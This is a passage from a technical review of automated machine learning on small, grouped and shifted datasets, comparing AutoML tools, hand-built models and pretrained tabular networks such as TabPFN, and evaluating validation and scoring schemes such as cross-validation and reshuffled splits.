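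*Beyond IID* provides the most direct evidence. It tuned three types of model on datasets where the test set contained new groups or later dates, once with random validation splits and once with splits that matched the test set. The matching splits gave better test results on average for all three types, with clear gains for a linear model and LightGBM, a gradient-boosting tool, but hardly any change for an average of many random trees. The comparison used only one test split per dataset and pooled grouped data with time-ordered data, so the benefit for grouped data alone is uncertain.

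The column that identifies the group, such as a patient number, can also cause problems because models can easily use it to memorise labels. In *Beyond IID*, dropping this column improved most models' results when each row had its own label. An exception was TabPFN-2.6, a network pretrained on many other tables, which did better with the column left in.

Tuned models did comparatively well on the benchmark's 18 grouped datasets, where a tuned neural network ranked first, ahead of pretrained models that need no tuning. Only 5% of the pairwise differences between methods were statistically significant, so the rest of the ranking is unreliable. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a newer pretrained model matches the best tuned ones on grouped datasets of up to 100,000 rows.

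Grouping both splits takes a lot of computation. Testing on each of 87 people without using that person's data in the search requires 87 searches. PainNAS, the architecture search for pain recordings, instead holds people out in blocks and runs one search per block. For each person, it then retrains the chosen network on the other 86.

| People excluded from each search | Searches | Accuracy, two classes | Accuracy, several pain levels | Time for two classes |
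|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 82.7% | 35.6% | not given |
| 17–18 | 5 | 83.3% | 35.0% | 8.7 hours |
| 8–9 | 10 | 83.8% | 35.8% | not given |
| 4–5 | 20 | 83.7% | 35.6% | not given |
| 1 | 87 | 82.3% | 34.4% | 72.8 hours |

Five searches did about as well as 87 and took an eighth of the time. Including the test people's data in the search didn't noticeably raise the score, perhaps because one person among 87 has little influence on the choice of network. In a dataset of 10 patients, each would have much more influence. Every version in the table split the data by person, so the experiment can't show how a random split would have affected the results.

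AutoML software can't account for rows 1 to 50 belonging to one patient unless the user supplies that information. By default, H2O AutoML releases from around 2023 assigned rows to folds without regard to groups, but the user could name a column that fixed the folds. TPOT releases from the same period also ignored groups by default, but accepted group labels together with a grouped splitter. Defaults can change between versions, so users should check the documentation for their version.

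With any tool, a user can at least group the outer test by rerunning the tool for each held-out site. *Ultrasonic Texture Analysis for Predicting Acute Myocardial Infarction* used leave-one-source-out testing with H2O AutoML. Outside AutoML, *bioLeak* (2026) describes an R package that can group both the outer test and the tuning by patient.

### Choosing settings that are stable across sources

If a dataset comes from several hospitals, it seems sensible to prefer a configuration that does equally well at all of them. PainNAS does something similar, subtracting the standard error across people from each network's average accuracy. This raised two-class accuracy from 82.3% to 83.7% in one family of networks but made no difference in another.

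*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, November 2026) tested the idea more carefully, using image collections made up of several domains, such as different camera locations or car models. For each task, Zaveri held out one domain as the target and chose among 64 configurations using only the other (source) domains.

The baseline was pooled validation, which scores each configuration on random held-out images from all the source domains. The alternative rule kept the 16 configurations with the best pooled scores. It then trained each of them repeatedly, leaving out one source domain at a time, and chose the one with the highest value of

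$$\bar{A} - s$$

where Ā is the average accuracy on the left-out domains and s is the standard deviation between them. Zaveri averaged this score over three seeds.

Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets, then applied it unchanged to two untouched ones with 14 target domains. The average gain was 0.097 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. The rule did better than pooled validation on five targets and worse on nine. Its largest gain was 2.7 points and its largest loss was 4.3. All 14 selected configurations had a better stability score than the baseline's choice, so the rule did what it was designed to do on the source domains, but this didn't reliably improve performance on the targets.

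The results also depended on the seed. Zaveri retrained each pair of selected configurations with five seeds, and in 11 of the 14 tasks the rule's choice won with some seeds and lost with others.

Other versions did no better. An earlier rule that gave extra weight to the worst source domain lowered accuracy on product reviews by 0.34 points when used with particle swarm search, a population-based method. In a later comparison of nine stability rules on all four image datasets, seven had a negative average effect, and the largest gain was 0.086 points.

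Zaveri suggests three possible reasons. The source domains may not differ from each other in the same way they differ from the target. The stability score also comes from models trained on one fewer domain than the final model. A standard deviation is a very rough estimate with only three source domains, as in one of the untouched datasets.

Even so, pooled scores are not trustworthy. In an earlier experiment with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the selected configurations averaged 94.4% in pooled validation but only 73.5% on the unseen domain. Pooled validation nevertheless chose settings about as well as the alternatives. Grouped testing is therefore essential for the reported score, but its benefit for choosing settings is less certain.

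The better results for matching splits in *Beyond IID* don't necessarily conflict with this. *Beyond IID* tuned whole models on tables, where some settings make memorising a group much easier. Zaveri tuned six training settings of one partly frozen image network, so the candidates may have differed less in how easily they could memorise a group.

### Adding the expected conditions to the training data

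Sometimes the user knows how conditions will change, for example that a camera will get dusty or tilt. In *Testing the Robustness of AutoML Systems*, Halvari, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2020) studied this case with an early fault-injection test. They deliberately corrupted images by adding random noise to the pixels or rotating each image by a random angle of up to 180 degrees. They tested TPOT, H2O AutoML and AutoKeras (which designs neural networks) on Digits, a set of 1,797 tiny pictures of handwritten numbers, and Fashion, a set of 70,000 pictures of clothing.

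| Dataset and tool | Clean test images | Noisy test, clean training | Noisy test, noisy training | Rotated test, clean training | Rotated test, rotated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, H2O | 98.7% | 67.6% | 84.2% | 28.9% | 83.8% |
| Digits, TPOT | 98.7% | 88.7% | 83.8% | 37.3% | 85.3% |
| Fashion, H2O | 90.5% | 44.9% | 82.1% | 23.3% | 79.2% |
| Fashion, TPOT | 88.2% | 49.2% | 78.2% | 23.6% | 76.0% |
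| Fashion, AutoKeras | 92.5% | 28.3% | 81.2% | 24.4% | 82.9% |

The first column of results is for models trained on clean images. These are the best test results from runs with different time limits, so they are somewhat optimistic, but that bias is far too small to explain the main differences. AutoKeras was the most accurate of the three tools on clean clothing images and the least accurate on noisy ones. A search that uses only clean data does not select for models that tolerate noise.

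Training on similarly corrupted images improved accuracy on corrupted test images in nearly every case. The exception was TPOT on the small Digits set, where training on noisy images lowered accuracy on them from 88.7% to 83.8%. Halvari and colleagues suggest that noise destroyed much of the information in an already small dataset, leaving too few good examples. Rotation keeps most of the information, and training on rotated digits helped a lot. But training on corrupted images reduced accuracy on clean ones, for example from 92.5% to 83.3% for AutoKeras with noise.

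The tools also built very different pipelines. On Digits, TPOT often used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by its most similar training examples, but it moved towards naive Bayes, a simple probability model, as the noise increased. On clean images from Fashion, the clothing dataset, it chose a random forest. H2O usually combined several models, from 6 to 341 on Digits. When time was short on Fashion, it sometimes returned a single gradient-boosting model, which performed better under heavy noise than the larger combinations from longer runs.

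The corruption did not cause all of these differences. In four six-hour runs on the same clean clothing images, AutoKeras chose networks with 68, 70, 483 and 483 layers.

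## When do automatically built models lose to hand-built ones?

On tables of a few hundred rows or fewer, automatically built models often fail to beat a plain linear model. They also lose when people know something about the problem that the software can't use. On larger tables they usually match or beat published hand-built models, though some of those were easy to beat. Since 2025, neural networks pretrained on artificial tables have done better than both automatically built and hand-built models on many small datasets, without needing a model search.

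### Logistic regression on 44 small tables

The most direct test on very small tables comes from Knauer and colleagues, who in 2024 ran five methods on PMLBmini, their suite of 44 two-class datasets with 32 to 500 rows. The hand-built method was logistic regression, which gives each column a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w\cdot x)}}$$

Training looks for weights that fit the labels without growing large. With the labels coded as −1 and 1, it minimises

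$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(b+w\cdot x_i)}\right) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

A larger λ pulls the weights towards zero and makes the model less sensitive to individual rows. The researchers fixed everything except λ, which they chose from four values by cross-validation. With only four candidates, luck inflates the best score much less than it would in a long search.

There were four rivals:

- AutoPrognosis searches over pipelines that end in logistic regression or a combination of decision trees.
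- AutoGluon trains a list of models and settings that did well on other datasets, then combines them.
- TabPFN and HyperFast are neural networks pretrained on other tables.

Each method had up to an hour per fold of a three-fold cross-validation. The comparison used AUC and was against the best rival on each dataset.

| Logistic regression compared with the best rival | Share of the 44 datasets |
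|---|---|
| Equal or better | 16% |
| Within 1% | 34% |
| Within 2% | 48% |
| Within 3% | 55% |

The 16% is a smaller defeat than it looks, because each method would come first on only 20% of the datasets if all five were equally good and never tied. Knauer and colleagues also picked the best rival for each dataset from the test scores, while a user has to choose one tool beforehand. But logistic regression was more than 3% behind on 45% of the datasets, so it isn't a safe choice everywhere.

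Many of the gaps in AUC are small enough to be due to chance. With 150 rows split equally between two classes, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.03. Across all 44 datasets, AutoPrognosis and TabPFN ranked significantly higher than logistic regression, while AutoGluon and HyperFast did not.

TabPFN's developers had used 45% of these datasets while designing it, which probably inflated its scores. When Knauer and colleagues removed the overlapping datasets, they found no significant differences among the five methods, but the smaller collection also had less power to detect them.

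Knauer and colleagues then looked for dataset properties that predict when the automated tools are worth using. Both tools gained most over logistic regression when the classes were hard to separate, which is plausible because a linear model can't follow a complicated boundary. But the researchers picked the strongest correlations from 3,932 candidate properties. With only 44 datasets and that many independent properties, the largest correlation would reach about 0.5 by chance. Many of the properties overlap, which lowers this figure, but the finding still needs checking on new datasets.

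### Twelve datasets from materials research

Engineers often have small datasets because each row is an experiment. In *Benchmarking AutoML for regression tasks on small tabular data in materials design*, Conrad, Mälzer and colleagues (2022) collected twelve such datasets on concrete, metals and fibre-reinforced plastics. Ten have fewer than 1,000 rows, and seven of those have fewer than 200. Researchers had already published at least one hand-built model for each dataset.

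They ran four tools, auto-sklearn, H2O AutoML, TPOT and MLjar, for 15 and for 60 minutes per split. Where the original paper didn't disclose its exact test rows, they used five random splits with the same proportions and repeated the search inside each. Their main score was

$$R^2_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R^2_{\text{AutoML}}}{R^2_{\text{literature}}}$$

where R² is the share of the variation in the target that a model explains. A value above 1 means that the tool beat the published model.

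On average, the tools slightly outperformed the hand-built models. The median relative score across tasks was 1.02 for auto-sklearn after 15 minutes and 1.01 for MLjar after 60, while TPOT stayed just below 1. The advantage looks larger when measured by typical prediction error, since the published error was 1.16 times auto-sklearn's. The two figures are compatible because if R² rises by 2%, from 0.93 to 0.949, the unexplained variation falls from 7% to 5.1%, and the error shrinks by a factor of √(7/5.1), or about 1.17. The error comparison also leaves out some tasks, including two that every tool lost, because the original papers didn't report that measure.

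The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Rows | Published model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force needed to pull a fibre out | 900 | Gradient boosting, tuned by hand | Tools reached up to 1.36 times the published R² |
| Strength of concrete | 1,030 | Boosted decision trees, tuned on a grid | auto-sklearn and MLjar did better |
| Tensile strength of steel | Largest dataset | Random forest with default settings | Close, but no tool had a better median |
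| Two strength measures of concrete with carbon nanotubes | 114 | One model predicting both measures | No tool did better on either |

The result on the concrete dataset is the most impressive, because more than 20 publications have analysed that data, but it depends on which published score the tools are compared with. Conrad and colleagues used an R² of 0.952 from ten-fold cross-validation. Another paper reports 0.979, but from a single split with 10% of the rows held out, so 0.952 is the fairer reference.

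On datasets with fewer than 200 rows, the tools no longer beat the published models consistently, and the outcome could depend on how the data were split. On a set of 122 measurements of how strongly reinforced plastic sticks to concrete, H2O's relative score ranged from −1.66 to 1.01. A negative score means the model did worse than always predicting the target's average. Most of the original papers used one split, so some of the published scores that the tools failed to match may have come from lucky splits.

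Conrad and colleagues also report a "best AutoML" result, which uses the tool with the highest average test score on each task. It did better than any single tool, and they recommend running several. The advice is reasonable, but the reported gain is too high because a user would have to choose among the tools by validation score.

### A student, a random forest and a points scale

Two clinical studies favour AutoML, but their results depend heavily on what it was compared with. *Physician-Friendly Machine Learning* (Padmanabhan, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) compared auto-sklearn with one graduate student who had earned an A in a machine-learning course. One of the study's two datasets was a well-known table of 303 heart patients, with 203 used for training and 100 for testing.

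| | Accuracy | AUC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate student | 0.84 | 0.82 | 432 hours |
| auto-sklearn | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.5 hours |

The difference in accuracy is one patient. The difference in AUC looks decisive, and Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the automated model generalises much better. But the student's AUC is suspiciously close to the accuracy. If someone computes an AUC from yes-or-no predictions instead of graded scores, the formula reduces to

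$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

which is nearly the same as accuracy when the classes are about equal in size. The study's other dataset has 70,000 patients, almost exactly half of them with heart disease, and there the student had an accuracy of 0.74 and an AUC of 0.73. The likeliest explanation is that the student's AUCs came from yes-or-no predictions and auto-sklearn's from probabilities. In that case, the comparison can't show which model ranks patients better.

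The time saving is also smaller than it looks. The 432 hours are 18 days counted at 24 hours each, so they measure elapsed time rather than work. On this small dataset, the student had a good model on the first day. The study does support the claim that someone without the student's training could have reached the same accuracy in half an hour.

Ou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning Model Development for Intracranial Aneurysm Treatment Outcome Prediction*, worked on a harder problem, predicting which brain aneurysms would fail to close after treatment. Their data covered 218 aneurysms in 182 patients, and only 24 treatments had failed. TPOT searched for about an hour, with 100 pipelines in each of ten generations. The researchers repeated everything on 20 random splits and reported both AUC and the area under the precision–recall curve. The second measure focuses on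 how well a model picks out the rare failures, and would be about 0.11 for a random ranking.

| Model | AUC | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on three variables | 0.745 | 0.432 |
| Published points scale | 0.771 | 0.496 |
| Random forest built by hand | 0.781 | 0.545 |
| TPOT | 0.823 | 0.632 |

The study's abstract gives TPOT's AUC as 0.832. TPOT's lead over the forest was statistically significant (p = 0.021), but the test treated 20 splits of the same aneurysms as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

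The random forest was also a weak baseline. Ou and colleagues tuned only its number of trees, not the settings that limit how closely each tree fits the data. They did this to imitate a clinical researcher without special training, and they acknowledge that the model wasn't optimal. Their result therefore shows that TPOT beats a beginner's random forest, but not that it beats a good hand-built model.

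The points scale assigns fixed points, such as two for an aneurysm larger than 10 mm and minus one for the use of a stent, and needs no training on the new data. It still did better than the logistic regression, even though the researchers had chosen the regression's three variables using all 218 aneurysms, including those in the test sets. With only 24 failures to learn from, weights based on earlier patients worked better than weights estimated from the new data.

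In the meningioma study described earlier, by contrast, H2O AutoML lost to logistic regression.

### nnU-Net, a pipeline that sets itself up by rules

For medical scans, the hand-built model to beat is usually nnU-Net, which outlines organs and tumours. People wrote its rules once, and the software applies them to each new dataset. As Becktepe, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-nnU-Net*, explain, it makes its choices in three ways:

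- Some settings are the same for every dataset, including the learning rate and the measure of error that training minimises.
- Others follow from measured properties of the dataset. Rules turn these properties into the preparation of the images and the shape of the network.
- A few depend on results. The software trains a two-dimensional network, a three-dimensional one and, if needed, a chain of two three-dimensional ones, all with five-fold cross-validation. It then keeps the best network or combination.

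Only the last group of choices uses validation scores, and with so few candidates, a lucky score can do little harm. This is probably a large part of why nnU-Net is hard to beat on small collections. An architecture search on 30 scans has to use those scans to find design choices that were already worked out for nnU-Net on many other datasets. The search also compares candidates using computing time that nnU-Net would use for training.

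### Does a search improve on the rules?

Becktepe and colleagues tested this by adding a search to nnU-Net. Their version, Auto-nnU-Net, can change training settings and parts of the network. It starts from nnU-Net's defaults, tries many variants with short training runs, and gives longer runs to the promising ones. The researchers also ran two other searches, one that changed only the training settings and one that could also redesign the network much more freely.

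They used all ten tasks of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon and submitted the results to its official test server, which holds the hidden labels. The scores below are Dice coefficients in per cent.

| Task | nnU-Net default | Auto-nnU-Net | Training settings only | Settings and free redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 93.33 | 93.46 | 93.28 | 93.35 |
| Prostate | 80.91 | 82.29 | 81.95 | 77.96 |
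| Spleen | 97.23 | 97.11 | 97.34 | 96.62 |
| Lung tumours | 67.14 | 68.78 | 69.70 | 69.83 |
| Colon tumours | 52.96 | 58.05 | 47.20 | 50.88 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 76.08 | 77.04 | 75.87 | 75.47 |

Auto-nnU-Net gained 0.96 points on average, but more than half of that came from the colon tumour task. Without that task, the average gain is 0.50 points. It is hard to draw conclusions from the colon tumour result because the scores of individual scans had a standard deviation of more than 30 points. The settings-only search averaged 0.2 points below the default, but without the colon tumour task it would have averaged 0.4 points above it.

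Some of the improvements that the searches found were specific to the validation scans. The settings-only search beat the default on eight of the ten tasks in validation but on only four on the test server, with one tie. The search with free redesign fell from six tasks to five, and Auto-nnU-Net fell from nine to eight.

Among the smallest datasets, results improved for the prostate and hardly changed for the heart. Dushatskiy and colleagues found a similar pattern in their comparison with nnU-Net, though they used different networks and heart scans.

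The experiments took about 60,000 GPU hours in total, with only one run of each search, so the study can't show whether a second run would find the same gains. It also used only the three-dimensional network, without nnU-Net's option of combining several networks. The complete nnU-Net might have been harder to beat, although combining networks would probably have helped the searched versions too.

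Becktepe and colleagues also applied the configuration found on each task to the other tasks, and the results suggest that good settings carry over between datasets. On half of the tasks, a configuration from another task scored higher than the one found for that task. But no configuration worked well on every task, and the one that ranked first on the most tasks still scored below the default on average because it did badly on the prostate task.

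### Models that predict without a search

Pretrained tabular models take the idea of learning from other datasets much further. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network now developed by the company Prior Labs. Its developers train it once, on a very large number of artificial tables. A program generates each table by inventing a relationship between the columns and the labels. The network sees most of the rows with their labels, predicts the hidden labels of the rest, and adjusts its weights to give the correct answers a higher probability. In symbols, training minimises

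$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)\right]$$

where D is the visible part of the table, x is a row with a hidden label y, and q is the network's prediction with weights θ. The average runs over all the tables that the program can generate. The lowest possible value belongs to a network that outputs

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \varphi)\, p(\varphi \mid D)\, d\varphi$$

Here φ is one of the relationships the program can generate, and p(φ | D) is its probability given the visible rows. A real network only approximates this.

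The user gives the model a complete training table together with the new rows. The network's weights do not change. In the latest version, the network compares each new row with the training rows and combines their labels, counting the more relevant rows more heavily. It does this for eight rearranged copies of the table and averages the results.

The main weakness of a search on small data is that it must pick one model. An ideal pretrained network instead averages over all the relationships that could explain the data. However, its averages will be wrong if real data follow relationships that the program generating its training tables rarely produces.

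The size of the datasets these models can handle has grown quickly. According to *TabPFN-3.5*, the first version handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and the September 2026 version handles a million rows and 6,000 columns.

### Where pretrained models stand on small tables

Most current comparisons use TabArena, a public leaderboard with 51 datasets. Its maintainers chose them from 1,053 candidates to represent real tables, as *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports, and they fixed all the splits in advance so that every method works with identical data, as *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one method's rating is Δ points above another's, it should win on a share of comparisons of about

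$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

The table shows some of the results for the 36 smallest datasets, with 500 to 10,000 training rows.

| Method | Type | Elo | Training time per 1,000 rows (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | Pretrained, with extra computation per table | 1824 | 1.5 |
| TabFM+ | System built on Google's pretrained model | 1806 | 10.7 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained | 1796 | 2.1 |
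| AutoGluon 1.6, noncommercial version | AutoML that includes pretrained models | 1734 | 19.6 |
| AutoGluon 1.6, "extreme" setting | AutoML that includes pretrained models | 1689 | 15.6 |
| RealMLP, tuned and combined | Neural network trained on each table | 1455 | 3,772 |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | Gradient boosting | 1372 | 892 |
| RealMLP, default settings | Neural network trained on each table | 1212 | 15.7 |
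| LightGBM, default settings | Gradient boosting | 1158 | 3.6 |

TabPFN-3.5's rating implies that it would beat the tuned RealMLP in about 88% of comparisons, with a tiny fraction of the training time. It would beat RealMLP with default settings in 97%, which is another example of a weak baseline making the winner look better.

The lead over AutoGluon is much smaller, equivalent to winning about 59% of comparisons with the noncommercial version, and the uncertainty ranges of the two ratings overlap. AutoGluon 1.6 now includes pretrained models itself, so this is no longer a comparison of search with pretraining.

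TabArena's smallest training sets have 500 rows, the upper limit of PMLBmini's range. *Beyond IID* covers part of the gap with a class of "tiny" datasets of 100 to 1,000 training rows. The three pretrained models it tested, all without tuning, led on these datasets and on those of up to 10,000 rows. Their competitors included linear models, gradient boosting and neural networks, each tuned with 25 random configurations. A bigger search might have narrowed the lead, or might have overfitted the tiny datasets. On the full benchmark, which includes tables of all sizes, at least one pretrained model significantly beat every other type of model on half of the datasets and matched the best of them on another fifth.

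Both sources involve people with an interest in the result. Prior Labs wrote the TabPFN-3.5 report and employs some of the people behind *Beyond IID* and TabArena. *Beyond IID* had shown that grouped and very wide data were weaknesses, and the developers adjusted TabPFN-3.5's artificial tables towards such data before testing it on the same benchmark.

How a model is given grouped data can change its ranking. TabPFN-3.5 came sixth on grouped datasets of up to 100,000 rows without the column that identifies the group, and first with it. For each type of model, the Prior Labs team had tried several ways of supplying that column and kept the one that helped most.

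A Leiden University group that doesn't make TabPFN reached a similar ranking. In *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026), Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues compared their own evolutionary tool, LACE, with several others. On the 45 classification tasks that every method could complete, the pretrained models TabICL and TabPFN-3 came first and second, and LACE came fourth, ahead of AutoGluon, auto-sklearn and H2O.

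The margins were small. The median lead over LACE was 0.26 points for TabICL and 0.34 for TabPFN-3, mostly in accuracy. The researchers also barred the search-based tools from using neural networks, so AutoGluon couldn't use pretrained models as it does on TabArena. Their tasks come from the AutoML Benchmark, where very small tables are rare.

These results update one of the two 2024 findings. Knauer and colleagues tested the first TabPFN, whose advantage may have come from datasets its developers already knew. Its successors perform best on newer collections of small tables, so a pretrained model is now the strongest default for an ordinary small table with independent rows. The other 2024 finding, that a search often gains little over logistic regression, still holds. None of the newer studies repeats the PMLBmini comparison, and the advantage of current pretrained models over logistic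 regression on 50 or 100 rows remains poorly measured.

Pretraining has not had the same success with scans. Becktepe and colleagues also tested MedSAM2, a large pretrained model for medical images, after retraining it on each task. In validation it did worse than nnU-Net on nine of the ten tasks, even though only MedSAM2 was given a box around the target, drawn using the correct labels.

### Why searches lose

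The usual explanation is that flexible models overfit small tabular datasets, and Knauer and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for their results. In their best example, a dataset on back pain, AutoPrognosis lost to logistic regression even though logistic regression was among its options. Having the right model in the search space doesn't help if noisy scores rank another model higher. In the glioma study described earlier, AutoML likewise kept choosing deep learning for a task where linear models did best.

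The danger lies in fitting a flexible model from scratch on a few rows and then using the same rows to decide whether to trust it. Flexibility alone can't explain the losses, because some flexible models do well on small datasets. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters and does very well on small tables because its developers set those parameters beforehand. TPOT's winning pipeline for the aneurysms used gradient boosting, also a flexible method, with only 24 failures to learn from.

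Comparing configurations also leaves less data for training. In *Beyond IID*, the tuned models for the smallest tables were averages of models each trained on four fifths of the training rows, while the pretrained models used all of them. All the methods in PMLBmini tended to do better with more rows, so training on fewer must hurt performance somewhat. But averaging over the folds recovers part of the loss, and nnU-Net does well even though it also trains each model on four fifths of the scans. None of these studies measured the effect separately, but it is probably a minor reason why automatically built models lose, unless a tool sets aside a large holdout.

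Short time limits explain very little of why automatically built models lose to hand-built ones on small tables. In the materials study, 60-minute searches generally did no better than 15-minute ones, and auto-sklearn's median score was slightly lower after the longer run, which Conrad and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The 30-hour searches by Fabris and Freitas also often gained little. Time limits matter more in architecture search, because training one network can take hours and a short search covers only a few candidates.

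There is clearer evidence that the tools lose because they lack domain knowledge. The two strength measures of nanotube concrete are related, and the published model predicted them together. All four tools can only treat each target as a separate problem, and they scored worse than the published model on both. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the published scores came from a single split with only about 23 test samples. But the tools' other limits also support this explanation. None of them can turn a chemical formula into columns of numbers, a common first step in materials research, so Conrad and colleagues had to leave out every dataset that needed this step. Their benchmark therefore excludes many of the problems on which a materials scientist would have the greatest advantage over the software.

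## Which changes to scoring and selection make a search more reliable?

The best-supported change is to score every configuration by cross-validation instead of on a single holdout. Averaging several good models also tends to beat picking one, at least on tables with 500 or more rows. Stopping the search early or choosing the winner more cautiously has smaller or less certain effects. Nested cross-validation and bootstrap bias correction correct the optimistic bias in the reported score but do not change the model.

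### Scoring on more splits

Schneider and colleagues reused the 14,400 random-search runs from their analysis of model families and metrics to estimate the effect of scoring on more splits. The table compares each method with a single holdout of 20% of the data. Test regret is again measured against the best configuration the search tried.

| Scoring method | Model fits for 200 configurations | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning when it occurs | Change in test regret |
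|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single holdout | 200 | ×1 | ×1 | 0 |
| Five random holdouts | 1,000 | ×0.77 | ×0.73 | −0.005 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 1,000 | ×0.75 | ×0.73 | −0.006 |
| Five repeats of five-fold | 5,000 | ×0.62 | ×0.61 | −0.007 |

Moving from a holdout to five-fold cross-validation reduced test regret slightly more than doubling the dataset from 500 to 1,000 examples did. Running the cross-validation five times reduced regret further, but the first round achieved nearly 80% of the total reduction in a fifth of the computing time.

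Five-fold cross-validation has an advantage over five random holdouts because it tests every example exactly once. In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) calculated that, for large datasets, five random holdouts have 1.8 times the variance of five-fold cross-validation, and a single holdout has 5 times the variance. These ratios match the earlier calculation for 100 patients.

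By this calculation, repeating the five-fold procedure should not help, but it did in the experiments. The calculation leaves out the variation between models trained on different subsets, which matters more when data are scarce. For the same reason, Eve and colleagues found that extra splits help more than the standard approximation suggests.

Whether the extra computing time matters depends on how long the model takes to fit. If one fit takes a second, a search over 200 configurations takes about 3 minutes with a holdout, 17 minutes with five-fold cross-validation and 83 minutes with five repeats of that cross-validation. For the prostate networks described earlier, which took two minutes per fit, the same searches would take 7 hours, 33 hours and a week.

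All the runs in the table tried the same number of configurations, so they don't show what happens when the number of fits is fixed and careful scoring means trying fewer configurations. That trade-off hurt the smallest architecture searches on medical scans.

Some versions of careful scoring take less computation. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison by Wainer and Cawley of 15 scoring methods for support vector machines, a family of classifiers. Two or three folds often worked about as well as five, which would reduce the number of fits for 200 configurations to 400 or 600. On 80 patients, however, two-fold cross-validation trains each model on only 40. Racing, another option, stops scoring a configuration once its first few folds look clearly worse than the leader's. Schneider and colleagues recommend revisiting it but did not test it.

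### Giving every configuration a new split

Most searches score all configurations on the same split, so that none gets an easier test than another. Nagler and colleagues instead drew a new random split for every configuration, a method called reshuffling. It requires no additional fits.

Reshuffling makes any single comparison less fair, but it can still help because a fixed split may favour a whole group of similar configurations at once. Suppose ten similar configurations have a true accuracy of 82% and ten others have 80%. If each holdout has 100 of the dataset's 500 examples, one score has a standard error of about 4 points.

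If the fixed split shifts the scores of all ten configurations in a group by the same amount, and the shifts for the two groups are unrelated, the search is effectively making one noisy comparison between groups. It picks from the better group about 64% of the time. Using a new split for each configuration raises this to about 70%, because the better group then has ten partly separate chances to produce the top score. But if the fixed split shifts all 20 scores by the same amount, the search ranks the configurations perfectly, and using new splits reduces how often it picks from the better group from 100% to about 75%.

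Nagler and colleagues describe the benefit as hedging against a split that makes every good configuration look bad. They proved an upper limit on how much worse the chosen configuration λ̂ can be, on average, than the best one λ*:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mu(\hat\lambda)-\mu(\lambda^*)\right] \le \sigma\sqrt{d}\,\left[8 + B(\tau) - A(\tau)\right]$$

Here μ is the true error, σ is the noise in the scores, and d is the number of settings to tune. τ² is the share of the correlation between configurations' scores that remains after reshuffling. B reflects the risk that a bad configuration wins by luck, and A reflects the chance that a good one does. Reshuffling lowers τ and can raise both terms. When the differences between configurations are large compared with the noise, A is zero and reshuffling can only make the limit worse. The constants inside A and B are too loose for numerical predictions,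 but simulations confirmed the pattern, with reshuffling helping when the best configurations were close in quality and their errors were only weakly correlated.

How much correlation remains after reshuffling depends on the scoring method. When each holdout contains 20% of the data, a fifth of the correlation remains with a single holdout and 56% with five random holdouts. With five-fold cross-validation, all of it remains because every configuration is still tested on every example, so reshuffling should make almost no difference.

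Nagler and colleagues' experiments, which produced the reshuffling collection described earlier, largely agreed. With AUC as the metric, a reshuffled holdout performed about as well as ordinary five-fold cross-validation with a fifth of the fits. Reshuffling hardly changed the results of five-fold cross-validation. With log loss, reshuffling usually made the result worse on small datasets. The theory assumes that small changes in the training data barely change the loss, and log loss can violate this because a single confident mistake can greatly increase it.

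Schneider and colleagues reanalysed these runs, with the following effects of reshuffling:

| Runs | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning when it occurs | Change in test regret | Change in validation–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scoring methods and metrics | ×1.04 | ×1.05 | not significant | +0.017 |
| Single holdout with AUC | ×0.77 | ×0.76 | −0.006 | +0.055 |

The overall effect in the first row is close to zero because that row combines holdout runs with cross-validation runs, where reshuffling makes little difference, and includes log loss, where it often makes results worse. AUC probably benefits most because it was the noisiest of the three metrics in these experiments. In a separate analysis of AUC runs, switching from a holdout to five-fold cross-validation reduced test regret by 0.007, so reshuffling a holdout gives about three quarters of that improvement.

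Drawing a new validation set for each configuration makes the validation score less trustworthy, even when the model improves. In the earlier example, 50 configurations, each with a true accuracy of 80%, produced a winning score of 84% on a fixed set of 100 examples. If each configuration were scored on a new draw of 100 examples from 500, the winning score would be about 88%.

Reshuffling also helped in two earlier studies that Schneider and colleagues summarise. In a 2018 doctoral thesis, Lévesque tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets and found that reshuffling improved the final models, especially with a holdout. Larcher and Barbosa (2022) redrew the split at every generation of population-based searches, which improved test results with less computation than cross-validation.

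Users may be reshuffling their data splits without knowing it. Nagler and colleagues checked twelve packages and found that nine used fixed splits, while the other three were inconsistent or unclear. In one example program for the tuning package Optuna, the split changes with every configuration because the code doesn't set a random seed.

### Bayesian search and early stopping

Bayesian search follows up on lucky scores, which could make it riskier than random search on noisy data. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two Bayesian tools, HEBO and SMAC3, over 250 configurations with AUC as the metric. The odds of overtuning were 1.09 times as high with HEBO and 1.21 times as high with SMAC3 as with random search, but when overtuning occurred, it was about a quarter smaller with the Bayesian tools. This may be because the surrogate model smooths noisy scores.

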